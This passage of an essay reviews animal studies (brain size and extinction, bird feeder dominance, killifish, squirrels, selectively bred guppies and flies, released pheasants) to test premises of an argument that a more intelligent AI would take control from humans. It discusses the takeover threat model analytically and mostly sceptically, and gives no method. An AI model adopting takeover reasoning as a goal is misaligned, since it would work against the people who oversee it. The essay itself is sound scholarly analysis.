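Abelson's explanation is that people changed the causes of extinction. For most of the past 40 million years, extinctions were rare, and an animal that could change its diet or build a warmer nest had a better chance of surviving a colder climate. Such changes often don't help against modern threats. As he told ScienceAlert, there is "no cognitive solution" for mammals in a forest that people are bulldozing. The evolutionary biologist Susanne Shultz, commenting on the 474-species study in Inside Science's *Big Brains Help Humans, May Spell Bad News For Other Mammals* (2016), made a similar point about small, hunted and fragmented populations.

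The type of threat explains part of the disagreement between the studies. González-Suárez and Revilla (2014), in *Generalized Drivers in the Mammalian Endangerment Process*, found that large, widespread mammals tend to be threatened by both hunting and land-use change, while small mammals with narrow ranges tend to be threatened by land-use change alone. Slow breeders are least able to withstand hunting. Flexible behaviour helps more against habitat destruction, at least where some habitat remains. But if hunting were the main reason that large-brained mammals are at risk of extinction, the link between brain size and risk should be strongest in large species, and Abelson found it strongest in small ones.

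Differences in breeding could explain why birds and mammals differ. Many birds share the work of feeding their chicks, so a large brain may slow them down less. The comparison is imperfect because the large bird study used innovation as its proxy and the mammal studies used brain size, and the two are only loosely related. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues cite an earlier study in which large brains did not raise extinction risk in birds. This supports the idea that large brains burden birds less, but it is not evidence that they protect birds.

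The late Quaternary extinctions are the hardest to reconcile with the other evidence. If human hunters caused most of them, as many researchers believe, then large brains helped mammals survive hunting, although innovation does not seem to help birds survive it now. Hunters with spears may have killed slowly enough for wary animals to learn to avoid them, whereas few animals can learn to avoid guns and snares. Alternatively, many of the animals may have died because the climate changed, in which case flexible behaviour would have helped mammals cope with the new conditions. The data on brains are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

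Those extinctions may also have affected the modern results. The AFP report *Big-brained mammals more likely to go extinct, study says* (2016) describes a related problem, which Abelson calls "endangerment filtering". Large North American mammals suffered heavy losses in the past, and the most vulnerable are now either extinct or recovering under protection, so they don't count as endangered today. Similarly, if many large, small-brained mammals died out thousands of years ago, studies of living species leave out the animals that a small brain harmed most. Large brains would then look worse for survival in modern data than they have been over the whole period of human expansion.

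### Apes, parrots and whales

The argument about AI takeover began with the example of the great apes. Every non-human species of great ape is endangered or critically endangered, and they breed extremely slowly. An orangutan mother typically gives birth about once every eight years, or to about one daughter every sixteen years, which is about 0.06 daughters a year. In the simple model above, the population will shrink if more than about 6% of adult females die each year, even if every daughter grows up to breed. At that birth rate, skill at finding food cannot make up for many deaths from hunting.

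The apes' intelligence has not protected them from a more intelligent species. This is consistent with the view, which someone persuaded by Russell's gorilla problem might hold, that being clever matters less than being cleverer than the competition. But people also endanger species that are not clever at all. AFP reports that about 41% of amphibian species face extinction, compared with 26% of mammal species, although amphibians have much smaller brains. If a wider gap in intelligence reliably meant a worse fate, frogs would generally be doing worse than apes, and they are not. People are destroying the habitats of both the apes and many of the frogs.

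The same parrot species can show both the benefit and the limits of a large brain. *Coevolution of relative brain size and life expectancy in parrots* reports that parrots with relatively large brains live longer, as the cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts, but also that longer-lived parrots are more likely to be threatened. Long-lived species usually breed slowly, so trappers who take adults for the pet trade do lasting damage. The demand for clever pets helped parrots colonise new countries but harms them at home, so a species may learn to live on garden fruit in foreign cities while trappers remove it from its native forest.

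The threat to whales came almost entirely from hunting. Sperm whales have the largest brains of any animal, yet twentieth-century whalers killed hundreds of thousands of them. Humpbacks fell to a small fraction of their former numbers, then recovered in many regions after governments agreed to stop hunting them. Their brains and breeding rate were much the same during the decline and the recovery, so the end of hunting explains the change.

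## Winning contests with other species

An AI takeover would have a winner and a loser, so the closest animal evidence comes from cases in which one species beats another in a contest for food, space or survival. Humans clearly caused the decline of the whales, but studies of establishment and extinction usually don't examine a second species. A bird can settle on a new island without displacing anything, and a mammal can die out because the climate changed.

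A species can win a contest with another in four main ways. It can fight, for example by driving the other off a carcass or out of a nest hole. It can use up a shared food first, in which case the two may never meet. It can eat the other. Or it can carry a disease that it tolerates and the other does not. Cognitive capacity might help with the first three, but it doesn't make an animal a better carrier of disease.

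Of the ways species compete, biologists know most about fights, because people can watch them. *Temporal avoidance as a means of reducing competition between sympatric species* points out that when two species compete only by depleting the same resource, it is harder to confirm that one is causing the other's decline.

### Fights at bird feeders

Each winter, thousands of volunteers across the United States and Canada count the birds at their feeders for a project called FeederWatch. Between November 2016 and April 2017, some of them also noted each time a bird of one species made a bird of another species leave. Miller, Bonter and colleagues (2017), in *Fighting over food unites the birds of North America*, used these records to rank 136 species by dominance. The volunteers had reported 7,653 displacements, according to Haigh (2018), in *When 136 Bird Species Show Up at a Feeder, Which One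 Wins?*

Many of these species never meet, so the team gave each one an ability score, much as chess federations rate players who have never faced each other. In the usual version of this method, the Bradley–Terry model,

odds that species A displaces species B = e^(score of A − score of B),

where e is about 2.72. The white-breasted nuthatch scored −2.51 and the red-breasted nuthatch −3.50. The difference is 0.99, which on this scale gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, so the white-breasted nuthatch should win about 73% of their encounters. The wild turkey came top with 66.93 and the Eurasian tree sparrow came last with −24.46, a gap so wide that the sparrow should never win.

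Miller and colleagues found that body mass largely predicted the ranking. There were a few rare loops, as in rock-paper-scissors. For example, house finches displace purple finches, purple finches displace juncos, and juncos displace house finches. The researchers later analysed 99,376 interactions, and Indiana Public Media reports that the turkey still came first and weight was still the best rule of thumb. *Burly bird gets the worm* (2018), a British study, found the same pattern in gardens. The two heaviest species, the greenfinch and the house sparrow, ranked highest, and the two lightest, the blue tit and the coal tit, ranked lowest. Blue tits learned to open milk bottles, while turkeys have few recorded innovations.

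Project FeederWatch's *Who is the toughest bird?* lists crows, jays, woodpeckers and blackbirds among the birds that did better than their weight would suggest, while doves, buntings and grosbeaks did worse. The success of crows and jays fits the idea that intelligence wins contests, but they might also owe it to aggression or strong bills. Woodpeckers have heavy bills and strong claws. Warblers and hummingbirds also outrank their weight, which Miller attributes to testosterone in the warblers and to the hummingbirds' constant practice at defending flowers.

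The pattern also has exceptions within the crow family, since the pinyon jay and the gray jay are both in the bottom twenty of the full ranking. They are weak counterexamples, though, because a low rank may reflect a shortage of observations. That is probably why the sharp-tailed grouse, which is far heavier than most feeder birds, is in the bottom twenty as well.

Nobody seems to have tested whether brain size predicts a species' rank at feeders after accounting for body mass. The test would be fairly easy, since brain measurements exist for more than 2,000 bird species. Leighton, Lamour and colleagues (2022) tested other traits in *Both morphological and behavioral traits predict interspecific social dominance in birds*. They found that longer-billed species rank higher than others of the same weight, and that species that fight more among themselves tend to rank lower against other species.

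Company also affects which bird wins. Living Bird's *Who Wins at the Bird Feeder* (2024) describes a study by Roslyn Dakin and Ilias Berberi, who used 6.1 million feeder observations to work out the usual group size of 68 species. They then compared group size with the results of 55,000 one-on-one encounters. Solitary species such as the white-breasted nuthatch won more often than sociable species of similar size, but sociable birds did better in company. Pine siskins lost most encounters when alone, but each bird was about twice as successful in a group of five. Northern cardinals, which are more solitary, did worse in groups, perhaps because they were watching one another.

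In a 2024 analysis, Gavin Leighton's team examined which bird species fight each other. Species that often share the same places fought less than their numbers would predict, while species that seldom meet fought more. Leighton's explanation is that birds learn which neighbours beat them and leave before a fight starts. If so, learning mainly helps the weaker bird avoid injury, not win.

### When the smaller bird wins

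Larger species also tend to win away from artificial feeders. Martin and Ghalambor (2014), in *When David Beats Goliath*, compiled 23,362 contests between 246 pairs of species: vultures at carcasses, hummingbirds at flowers, and birds that follow army ants to catch fleeing insects. The larger species won most of the contests in 82% of the pairs, and its advantage was greatest over close relatives.

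| Relationship between the two species | Pairs | Pairs in which the smaller species usually won |
|---|---|---|
| Same genus | 27 | 2 (7%) |
| Same family, different genus | 157 | 23 (15%) |
| Different families | 62 | 18 (29%) |

Martin and Ghalambor attribute this to traits that lineages acquire as they diverge. Some small species have evolved strong talons, faster acceleration or new ways of fighting. Some large ones have adapted to other tasks, such as climbing tree trunks, and fight less well as a result. The models did not include brain size. Brains also diverge over time, so they could explain some of the upsets, but the proposed explanations mostly involve muscle, agility and aggression.

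These contests are also very predictable. Martin, Freshwater and Ghalambor (2017), in *The outcomes of most aggressive interactions among closely related bird species*, examined 270 pairs of bird species, each pair from a single family. In 80% of the pairs, one species won at least four contests in five, and in almost half it won all of them. In 26 of the 28 pairs with data from several places, the same species came out ahead everywhere. The larger species was dominant in 87% of the lopsided pairs, and the winners were on average 57% heavier. One premise of the takeover argument is that one side can have a lasting advantage over another. Such advantages are common among birds, but they don't usually seem to come from cognitive capacity.

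A defender of premise 3, the claim that a large advantage in intelligence generally brings control, can reply that a squabble over a sunflower seed lasts only a second or two. That leaves no time to plan, set a trap or fetch help, which is how people have beaten much heavier animals. The objection is fair, because the bird contests are weak evidence about much larger differences in cognitive capacity or struggles that last for years. They show that ordinary differences rarely outweigh body mass in a brief fight.

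### Stealing food

Brain size does seem to matter in one kind of contest, stealing food. *Food stealing in birds* (Morand-Ferron, Sol and Lefebvre, 2007) reviewed 856 reports of birds taking food from other species. The thieves belonged to 197 species, about 2% of all bird species (*Thieves of a feather*, Science News Explores). Stealing was related to brain size, habitat and diet, but not to body size or aggression. Powell's *Winged Pirates* adds that relative brain size predicted stealing much better than body size did, and that most of the reports involve a smaller bird robbing a larger one, as when a gull robs a pelican.

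This review is the closest thing to a test of whether bigger brains help in contests between species, and it favours the brainier birds. A thief has to judge when another bird has food and when it is vulnerable, so a cognitive explanation is reasonable. But the review covered which species steal, and a species can try to steal often and still fail most of the time. Stealing from another species is also far from controlling it. A gull that robs pelicans depends on them to catch the fish, and would go hungry if it drove them away.

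Two other studies are relevant to the question but don't answer it. For *Cooperation, status, and altruism in a mixed society of Amazonian parrots*, Van Houtan, Rojas-Moscoso and colleagues watched parrots and macaws compete for space on a clay cliff in Peru. Rank mostly followed body size. The largest macaw won more than half its encounters with every other species, and the smallest parakeet never won. Species with smaller brains for their size scored higher on an index of sociality, but winning contests was only one of its nine components. The team had data on both brain size and win rates, so a direct comparison should be possible, although a dozen species would be too few to support a firm conclusion.

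In *Balancing conflict and coexistence*, researchers offered food to invasive monk parakeets and native city birds. The parakeets and the much heavier pigeons attacked each other equally, and neither parakeets nor magpies clearly dominated the other, although the researchers had expected the larger bird to win. The parakeets' success against pigeons might be partly due to their large brains, or to a beak that can crack nuts.

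### Finding food first

An animal can also beat a competitor without meeting it. Suppose that two species in a forest live on the same fruit. Each animal's intake depends on how much fruit there is and how good the animal is at finding it, so

daily intake = (skill at finding fruit) × (fruit available).

A population holds steady when intake matches what each animal needs. The amount of fruit at which a species breaks even is therefore

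break-even level = (daily need) ÷ (skill).

In this simple case, the species with the lower break-even level wins. Its population keeps growing and eating until too little fruit is left to sustain the other. The numbers below are invented.

| Species | Skill | Daily need | Break-even level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small brain | 1.0 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Large brain that is cheap to run | 1.2 | 11 | 9.2 |
| Large brain that is expensive to run | 1.2 | 13 | 10.8 |

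A brain that makes an animal 20% better at finding fruit is worth having if it raises the animal's food needs by 10%, but not if it raises them by 30%. There is a benefit to weigh against the extra food needed only if real brains improve foraging, as biologists had mostly assumed.

In *Smarter foragers do not forage smarter*, Hirsch, Kays and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. For part of the year, four mammals there feed mainly on the fruit of one tree, *Dipteryx oleifera*. Two are monkeys, and the other two, the kinkajou and the coati, are members of the raccoon family with smaller brains. The team mapped nearly all the flowering trees with drones and fitted 48 animals with collars that recorded their position every four minutes. They analysed the movements of 42 of these animals, measuring efficiency as the time an animal spent active in the fruit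 trees divided by the distance it travelled that day.

The last column of the table comes from dividing the species averages, so it is only a rough guide to the daily figures the team analysed.

| Species | Brain mass | Actual ÷ expected brain | Active minutes in fruit trees per day | Distance per day | Minutes per kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capuchin monkey | 70 g | 4.2 | 83 | 3.5 km | 24 |
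| Spider monkey | 105 g | 2.9 | 119 | 3.1 km | 39 |
| Kinkajou | 33 g | 1.9 | 76 | 2.9 km | 26 |
| Coati | 44 g | 1.2 | 138 | 3.5 km | 39 |

The monkeys were no more efficient than the other two species. Clever foragers might fill up early and spend the rest of the day resting or playing, so Hirsch and colleagues also looked at the first two and first four hours of activity, when the animals were hungriest. The monkeys had no advantage then either. All four species visited between about four and twelve fruit trees a day, while simulated animals wandering at random found less than one, so even the coatis clearly knew where they were going.

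The measure counts time in the tree rather than fruit eaten, which is a serious weakness. A monkey that ate twice as fast as a coati and then left would score worse. Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that the species may differ in how fast they eat, how much they get out of each fruit and how much energy they spend on travel. The study also compares only two monkey species with two species from one other family, much like the comparison of crows and quails. A large brain may also help with food that is hard to reach rather than hard to find. Capuchins, which have the largest relative brains of the four species, are the only ones observed using tools in the wild.

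### Killifish in crowded streams

An experiment in Trinidad gives better evidence that brains help animals compete. Killifish there live in some streams with predators and in others without. In streams without predators, the fish are crowded and short of food, and they have larger brains. Matthew Walsh, Kaitlyn Howell and their colleagues moved fish from streams with predators into crowded streams without them. After 30 days, the transplanted fish with larger brains had grown faster, according to the University of Texas at Arlington's *UTA study* (2022). The transplanted fish that the team recaptured also had larger brains than those it never found.

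Among the fish that already lived in the crowded streams, brain size made no difference to growth. *Transplant experiments demonstrate that larger brains are favored in high competition environments* (2022) also reports no sign of selection for larger brains in populations that were already adapted to their streams. A large brain therefore seems to have helped when a fish faced a new and harder situation, as the cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts.

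The fish were competing with other killifish, so the experiment does not show that a larger-brained species would displace a smaller-brained one. The team also did not choose which fish had large brains, so good health might explain both larger brains and faster growth. Maggioni, Walsh and Dunlap (2026), in *Trinidadian Killifish (Anablepsoides hartii) From Streams With Parasitic Intestinal Nematodes*, found that killifish from streams with a parasitic gut worm have smaller brains and produce fewer new brain cells. If some of the transplanted fish carried the worm, it could have shrunk their brains and slowed their growth without one causing the other.

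The same work reports that killifish that share a stream with guppies are more often infected and less likely to survive. Guppies may harm killifish partly through disease, and that effect doesn't depend on which fish is smarter.

### Grey squirrels and red squirrels

Grey squirrels, which people brought from North America to Britain in the nineteenth century, have since replaced native red squirrels across most of England and Wales. Neither species was clearly better in the puzzle tests described earlier.

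Grey squirrels can adjust when a learned method stops working. In *Inhibitory control and memory in the search process for a modified problem*, Chow, Lea and colleagues (2019) tested five captive greys that were used to pushing levers to release hazelnuts from a box. When the squirrels had to pull the levers instead, they still got at least four of the five nuts on average. The experiment included no red squirrels, so it cannot show that greys adjust better than reds.

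Other differences explain more directly why grey squirrels replace reds. Greys are much heavier, live at higher densities in broadleaved woods and digest acorns better. They also carry squirrelpox, a virus that rarely harms them but kills most of the reds that catch it. Reds disappear much faster where the greys carry the virus. Disease is not the only cause, because greys have also replaced reds in parts of Italy, where squirrelpox does not seem to be present.

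In parts of Ireland and Scotland, the replacement of red squirrels by greys has reversed because the pine marten, a native predator related to the weasel, has returned. Twining, Montgomery and colleagues investigated why martens harm greys more than reds in *Native and invasive squirrels show different behavioural responses to scent* (2020). They put feeders and cameras at ten sites with red squirrels and ten with greys in Northern Ireland. After a week, they sprayed each feeder with water containing marten droppings.

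Red squirrels then visited less often, stayed for less time, ate less and spent more time looking around. At four sites they did not return during the two days the team analysed. Greys kept visiting and were, if anything, less watchful than before. Twining and colleagues suggest that reds evolved alongside martens and so recognise their smell as dangerous, while greys do not. The team used only one scent, so the reds might have been reacting to any strange smell. But martens eat greys more often than reds where both are available, which fits the explanation.

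An animal can be good at getting nuts out of a box and still not recognize the smell of a marten. This knowledge can come from evolution or experience, and grey squirrels may yet acquire it. Twining and colleagues mention that moose became very wary of wolves within a single generation. For now, whether grey or red squirrels win depends on whether martens are present, so the result can change without any change in the squirrels' brains.

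### Dingoes and thylacines

The thylacine, a striped, dog-like marsupial, disappeared from mainland Australia a little over 3,000 years ago, not long after people brought the dingo there. The Tasmanian devil, another marsupial, vanished from the mainland around the same time. Both survived in Tasmania, which dingoes never reached. Dembitzer and colleagues mention a hypothesis that dingoes outcompeted both animals partly because dingoes had larger brains.

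The timing makes it plausible that dingoes were involved, but it does not show that their brains gave them the advantage. Dingoes hunt in groups and were probably heavier than female thylacines on the mainland, so they may simply have killed the thylacines. The mainland's human population was also growing, and its climate was becoming drier and less predictable. Tasmania differed in these respects as well as in having no dingoes, so comparing it with the mainland does not isolate the effect of dingoes.

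If the brain hypothesis is right, the dingo's replacement of the thylacine across mainland Australia is one of the better animal examples for premise 3, because the dingo had the larger brain. But it is a single case with several possible explanations, and researchers cannot test whether a dingo with a smaller brain would also have replaced the thylacine. The thylacine's later extinction in Tasmania is easier to explain. Farmers blamed thylacines for killing sheep, the government paid a bounty for dead ones, and the last known thylacine died in a zoo in 1936.

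### The snake and the crow

The brown tree snake reached the Pacific island of Guam soon after the Second World War, probably in military cargo. It climbs trees at night and eats eggs, chicks and sleeping adult birds. By the 1980s, it had wiped out most of the island's native forest birds, which had evolved without any predator of this kind.

One of those birds was the Mariana crow, a member of the crow family, which dominates records of innovation in birds. Adult crows are too big for most of the snakes to swallow, and the species outlasted many smaller birds, but snakes kept eating its eggs and young. Conservationists put electric barriers on the trunks of nesting trees and brought in more crows from the neighbouring island of Rota, but the species had disappeared from Guam by the early 2010s. It survives on Rota, where the snake has not become established.

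This case counts against premise 3. Birds have far more neurons than reptiles of the same weight, so a defender cannot dismiss the comparison, as they can many others, by saying that the two species are too close in ability. The snakes still won, by preying at night on birds that had no defence ready. Learning that a snake is dangerous does not help a crow much if snakes can climb to its eggs in the dark.

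People have had mixed success against the same snake. They have trapped it, trained dogs to find it, and dropped dead mice containing a painkiller that is poisonous to snakes, yet it still lives all over Guam. Cargo inspections, however, have helped keep it from settling in Hawaii. A crow could not attempt planning of that kind, which organisations have carried out over decades. This supports the idea that human abilities differ from a crow's in ways that matter for control, but the snake's survival on Guam shows how long a much less intelligent opponent can hold out.

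### After the dinosaurs

Mammals owe their present position partly to an asteroid impact. They had lived alongside dinosaurs for well over 100 million years without displacing them, although mammals generally had larger brains for their size. The impact, 66 million years ago, killed off all the dinosaurs except birds.

In *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction*, Ornella Bertrand and colleagues (2022) scanned fossil skulls and found that mammals' bodies grew faster than their brains for roughly the first ten million years after the extinction, so their relative brain size fell. Size seems to have been more useful than intelligence while there was plenty of unclaimed food and space.

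Relative brain size increased later and independently in several groups. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that by then mammals had filled the forests and competition had intensified. The fossils cannot confirm that competition was the cause, but the idea is consistent with the killifish results, where larger brains seemed to help fish that arrived in an already crowded stream.

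## What extra cognitive ability costs an animal

The killifish experiment could not show whether larger brains made the fish grow faster, and comparisons between species leave similar doubts about cause and effect. Biologists can get better evidence of causes by breeding animals for cleverness and checking what else changes, or by testing the cognitive ability of individuals of one species and then following them in the wild.

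### Three kinds of cost

Brains need so much energy partly because nerve cells, even when idle, pump charged particles across their membranes to stay ready to fire. Learning has other drawbacks besides this use of energy.

Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019), in *What are the costs of learning?*, distinguish costs by when an animal incurs them. Constitutive costs come from having an ability, whether or not the animal uses it, and induced costs come from using it. In fruit flies, for example, forming long-term memories reduces resistance to hunger and thirst, and flies short of food may stop forming them. Ecological costs come from the time learning takes, poor performance in the meantime, and learning something that turns out to be wrong.

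### How selective breeding helps

In a selection experiment, researchers measure a trait in each generation and breed only from the animals that score highest. They usually keep control lines from the same stock, in which they choose parents at random. After some generations, they compare the two sets of animals on traits that nobody selected for. The standard formula for the expected change is

change per generation = heritability × (average of chosen parents − average of population).

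The heritability of relative brain size in guppies is about 0.63, so if the parents chosen for breeding have brains 10% larger than average, their young should have brains about 6% larger than average.

In a small breeding line, genes for a short life could become common by chance. Researchers therefore keep several separate lines, since the same accident is unlikely to happen in all of them. The number of lines can matter more than the number of animals. Selective breeding controls for ancestry, diet and upbringing much better than comparing species does, but it does not fully isolate cognition. Genes often affect several traits at once, so breeding for large brains may also select for boldness.

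### Flies that learned well and competed badly

In *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003), Mery and Kawecki studied fruit flies they had bred for better learning. To breed them, they offered flies orange and pineapple jelly, one of which contained bitter quinine. Later they offered both flavours without quinine and bred from the eggs laid on the one that had not been bitter, so flies that remembered which flavour had been bitter left more descendants.

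The larvae of these flies survived less well than control larvae when they had to compete for scarce food. The result held across replicate populations, and crosses between them ruled out inbreeding as the cause. Larvae in a vial of food have little use for an adult's memory of where to lay eggs, so the capacity for this memory seems to reduce survival even when it isn't used.

The trade-off also seems to work in reverse. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports that flies that adapted to a poor diet became worse learners. In *Adaptation to Abundant Low Quality Food Improves the Ability to Compete*, Vijendravarma, Narasimha and Kawecki (2012) kept six populations on poor food for 84 generations and found that their larvae became better competitors than larvae from six control populations. In *Learning ability and longevity*,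 Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found a similar trade-off between learning and lifespan. Flies bred for better learning died younger, and flies bred for long life learned almost 40% less well when young, although that difference disappeared with age.

Breeding animals for traits other than learning can also put them at a disadvantage. Vijendravarma and colleagues note that breeding flies for fast development, or for resistance to disease or parasitic wasps, has made their larvae worse competitors. In *Parallel and costly changes to cellular immunity*, researchers bred three species of fly to resist parasitic wasps. With plenty of food, the resistant larvae competed as well as the controls. With a tenth as much food, fewer than half as many survived. A trait that seems harmless in a well-fed laboratory animal could therefore be a serious disadvantage in the wild.

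### Guppies with larger brains

A group led by Alexander Kotrschal and Niclas Kolm bred guppies for relative brain size. They could weigh a brain only by killing the fish, so they let each pair breed first and then kept the young of the parents with the largest or smallest brains. Starting with 75 pairs in each of three replicates, they produced three large-brained lines and three small-brained ones. After two generations, the lines differed by 9% in relative brain size but not in body size.

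*Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy* (2013) reported the group's first results. Large-brained females did better at a learning task involving numbers, but large-brained fish had smaller guts and 19% fewer offspring (about 15% according to a later paper by the group). Larger brains did not help with every task. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* describes a test of 96 females from later generations, in which the rewarded choice kept switching. By then the lines differed by about 15% in brain size and 12% in number of neurons, but brain size did not predict how the fish learned.

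The guppies' smaller guts fit the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which holds that animals can support larger brains by shrinking another organ that uses a lot of energy. But Wilcox notes in *Expensive Organs* that comparisons among primates do not support a trade-off between gut and brain. Leslie Aiello, who helped propose the hypothesis, told National Geographic that she was wary of extending the guppy result to other animals, which may support their brains in other ways.

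Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, then tested whether larger brains helped guppies survive predators. They put 800 guppies into each of six artificial streams, with equal numbers of each sex and brain type. After six weeks, they added a pike cichlid, a natural predator of guppies, to each stream and counted the survivors every week. They supplied almost unlimited food, so starvation is an unlikely cause of death.

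After 13 weeks with the predator, about 50% of the large-brained females were still alive, compared with 44% of the small-brained ones. Survival among males did not differ detectably (38% and 40%). Large-brained males are more colourful, so predators may have found them more easily, which would cancel any benefit of a better brain, but the experiment did not test this. Large-brained fish of both sexes are also more exploratory and have a weaker hormonal response to stress, so the females' advantage may not come entirely from better learning.

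A rough calculation shows how close the costs and benefits are. Suppose that

lifetime offspring = (offspring per week) × (average weeks survived),

and that each group of females keeps dying at the rate seen in the streams.

| Females living with a predator | Alive after 13 weeks | Average weeks survived | Offspring per week (small-brained = 1) | Lifetime offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-brained | 43.6% | 15.7 | 1.00 | 15.7 |
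| Large-brained | 50.2% | 18.9 | 0.81 | 15.3 |

The gain in survival almost exactly cancels the loss of offspring. With the later figure of 15% fewer offspring, the large-brained females do slightly better overall. The calculation ignores ageing and assumes that offspring numbers differ by the same percentage throughout life, so it cannot show which type would do better in a real river. It does suggest that a modest change in the number of predators could determine the outcome.

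Where there are no predators, a larger brain looks like a clear disadvantage for guppies. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019), in *Large brains, short life*, found that in safe conditions, large-brained guppies of both sexes lived 22% shorter lives than small-brained ones. A female with 78% of the lifespan and 81% of the breeding rate would leave about 63% as many young. Large-brained mammal species tend to live longer than small-brained ones, but they have had millions of years to evolve other traits that go with a long life, while the guppies had only a few generations.

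Evidence from wild guppies only partly agrees with the stream experiment. *Male guppies grow larger brains in response to predator exposure* reports that males from rivers with many predators had brains 17% heavier for their body size than males from safer waters, but females showed no such difference. The stream experiment would suggest the opposite, since only females benefited there.

### Knowing when to give up

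In *Revisiting the social brain hypothesis*, van der Bijl, Buechel and colleagues (2018) used the same breeding lines to test directly whether brain size affects contests. They staged contests between pairs of large- and small-brained males and worked out from the fishes' movements when one became dominant. Contests ended much sooner when the loser had a large brain, but the winner's brain size had no detectable effect on their length.

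The researchers attribute this to large-brained males being better at judging when they are going to lose. That would save them energy and injury without helping them win, much as Leighton suggests that birds at feeders learn which neighbours to avoid. Large-brained males may instead be less inclined to fight. *The link between brain size, cognitive ability, mate choice and sexual behaviour* reports that large-brained males made fewer dominance displays when rivals were present.

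The result for losers is fairly robust. In the team's supplement, *Large brain losers*, it stayed statistically significant in 36 of 45 versions of the analysis and never changed direction. The result for winners is less certain, because its margin of error includes an effect as large as the one for losers.

### Wasps that learned almost for free

Liefting and colleagues looked for similar costs in *Nasonia vitripennis*, a small wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae. They let females feed on a pupa on blue or yellow paper for an hour, then tested a day later whether the wasps headed for the same colour. They divided one laboratory stock into eight groups, breeding from the quickest learners in four and from randomly chosen mothers in the other four. Ten generations of selection raised the learning score from 23 to 34, on a scale where 0 means random choice and 100 means every wasp chose correctly.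 The share of correct choices rose from about 62% to 67%.

The selected wasps matched the controls in body size, fat reserves, number of eggs and number of offspring. Their brains were no larger, and although they remembered better after one day, their memory over the next four days was no worse. Among 320 females, the selected wasps had a 22% higher death rate than the controls, but the 95% interval ran from 12% lower to 69% higher, so the data are consistent with either no effect on lifespan or a large increase in mortality.

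Liefting and colleagues did infer that learning well carries a small disadvantage. Twenty-two generations after they stopped selecting some of the lines, those lines still learned better than the controls, but not as well as lines given three further rounds of selection. They interpret the gap as a slow decline towards ordinary learning, as expected if good learners left slightly fewer offspring. But the extra rounds may have improved the second set of lines instead. Scores varied too much between generations for the team to check whether the first set had declined.

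The wasps lived in warm, safe conditions, and the long-lived ones had as much honey as they needed. In flies, the drawbacks of learning appeared when food was scarce, so a harsher test might have revealed greater drawbacks in the wasps. Alternatively, their learning may have improved too little to do much harm. Either way, the experiment is a reason not to assume that every gain in learning has serious drawbacks.

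### Pheasants released into the wild

Laboratory animals live without most of the dangers that make learning useful or harmful. Madden, Langley and colleagues (*The quick are the dead*, 2018) avoided this problem by studying pheasants, which people in Britain routinely rear in captivity and release. They reared 200 chicks in each of two years, giving all the birds much the same early experience. Each chick learned where to find mealworms, and the researchers then swapped the rewarded and unrewarded places. In the second year they used colours instead of places. They released the birds at ten weeks old and recorded which survived the next 60 days.

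Of the 154 birds with complete data, 76 survived. The survivors had been about 30% slower than the others to reverse what they had learned. After adjusting for sex, body mass and year, the analysis implies that a bird whose choices improved by ten percentage points more than another's during the reversal had about 20% lower odds of surviving. Learning the first task quickly helped heavy birds survive but seemed to harm light ones.

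Madden and colleagues considered three explanations for why birds that were quick to reverse survived less well. These birds might have been worse at some other mental task, but they were not detectably worse at the first task. They might have been bolder and wandered into danger. They did explore more as chicks, but exploration did not predict survival. Inflexibility might also have been useful, because the farm had feeders that were always full. A bird that stuck to one feeder could learn the nearby hiding places and meet fewer foxes.

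The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect was similar in both years, but in separate analyses it was significant only in the first. In that year, the team counted a bird as dead once cameras stopped recording it, so they may have included some explorers that had left the farm. This was probably rare, since only one of 30 radio-tagged birds turned up elsewhere. The team also used an awkward measure of learning speed, the share of correct choices in a bird's last 15 attempts minus the share in its first 15. A bird that learned after five attempts might go from 10 correct to 15, while a slower bird that went from 3 to 12 would get a higher score.

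Most comparable studies instead link better cognitive performance to better survival or breeding. Madden and colleagues cite findings that African striped mice that escaped from mazes quickly were more likely to live until the breeding season, and that female Australian magpies that did well on four tests bred more successfully. They suspect, however, that biologists are less likely to look for or publish cases in which "poor" performance is an advantage. Whiteside, Sage and Madden (2016), in *Multiple behavioural, morphological and cognitive developmental changes arise from a single alteration*, also found that pheasant chicks reared with perches later died less often in the wild. The perches changed the birds' cognition, but also their bodies and where they slept, so the lower death rate cannot be credited to cognition alone.

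### When a better brain is worth its price

Cognitive capacity uses resources that an animal could otherwise put into growth, immunity, eggs and everything else that helps it leave descendants. Extra capacity spreads through a population only if it adds more descendants than the same resources would elsewhere. Theory predicts that learning is most useful where conditions change, but slowly enough for an animal to use what it has learned. Where conditions never change, instinct does the same job with fewer resources.

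Kotrschal and colleagues suggest that animals with small brains and many offspring should do well where food is plentiful and predators are few, and animals with large brains where food is patchy and predators are common. Cognitive ability can decline when selection no longer favors it. In one experiment, Brian Hollis and Tadeusz Kawecki forced male flies, which normally fight rivals and court many females, into monogamy (New York Times, 2014). After a few dozen generations, the males had become worse at learning.

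An ability can be very useful and still be rare because each small increase does an animal more immediate harm than good. This gives defenders of premise 3, the claim that a large advantage in intelligence generally brings control, a reasonable answer to a sceptic who asks why evolution hasn't produced far more intelligence if it is so powerful. It is not evidence that a much cleverer animal would gain control. The guppy lines differed by only about 15% in brain size, far less than humans and chimpanzees do, and nobody has bred animals whose brains differ by that much. Whether machines face comparable drawbacks is a separate question.

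## How humans came to dominate other species

Large brains need a lot of energy, in humans as in other animals, yet human brains grew much larger than those of other apes. Humans also gained control over other species. According to premise 2 of the takeover argument, they have this control because they are more intelligent. If intelligence were the whole explanation, human power should have grown along with the human brain.

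### Old brains and recent power

Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. Lefebvre's plot shows hominin brain volumes rising throughout the period from 3.2 million to 10,000 years ago. By about 300,000 years ago, some people in Africa had brains of roughly modern size. The dates below for the human expansion come from *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011).

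| Event | Years ago (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Brains reach roughly modern size | 300,000 |
| People spread from Africa into Asia | 60,000–50,000 |
| People reach Australia | 45,000 |
| People reach the Arctic Ocean | 30,000 |
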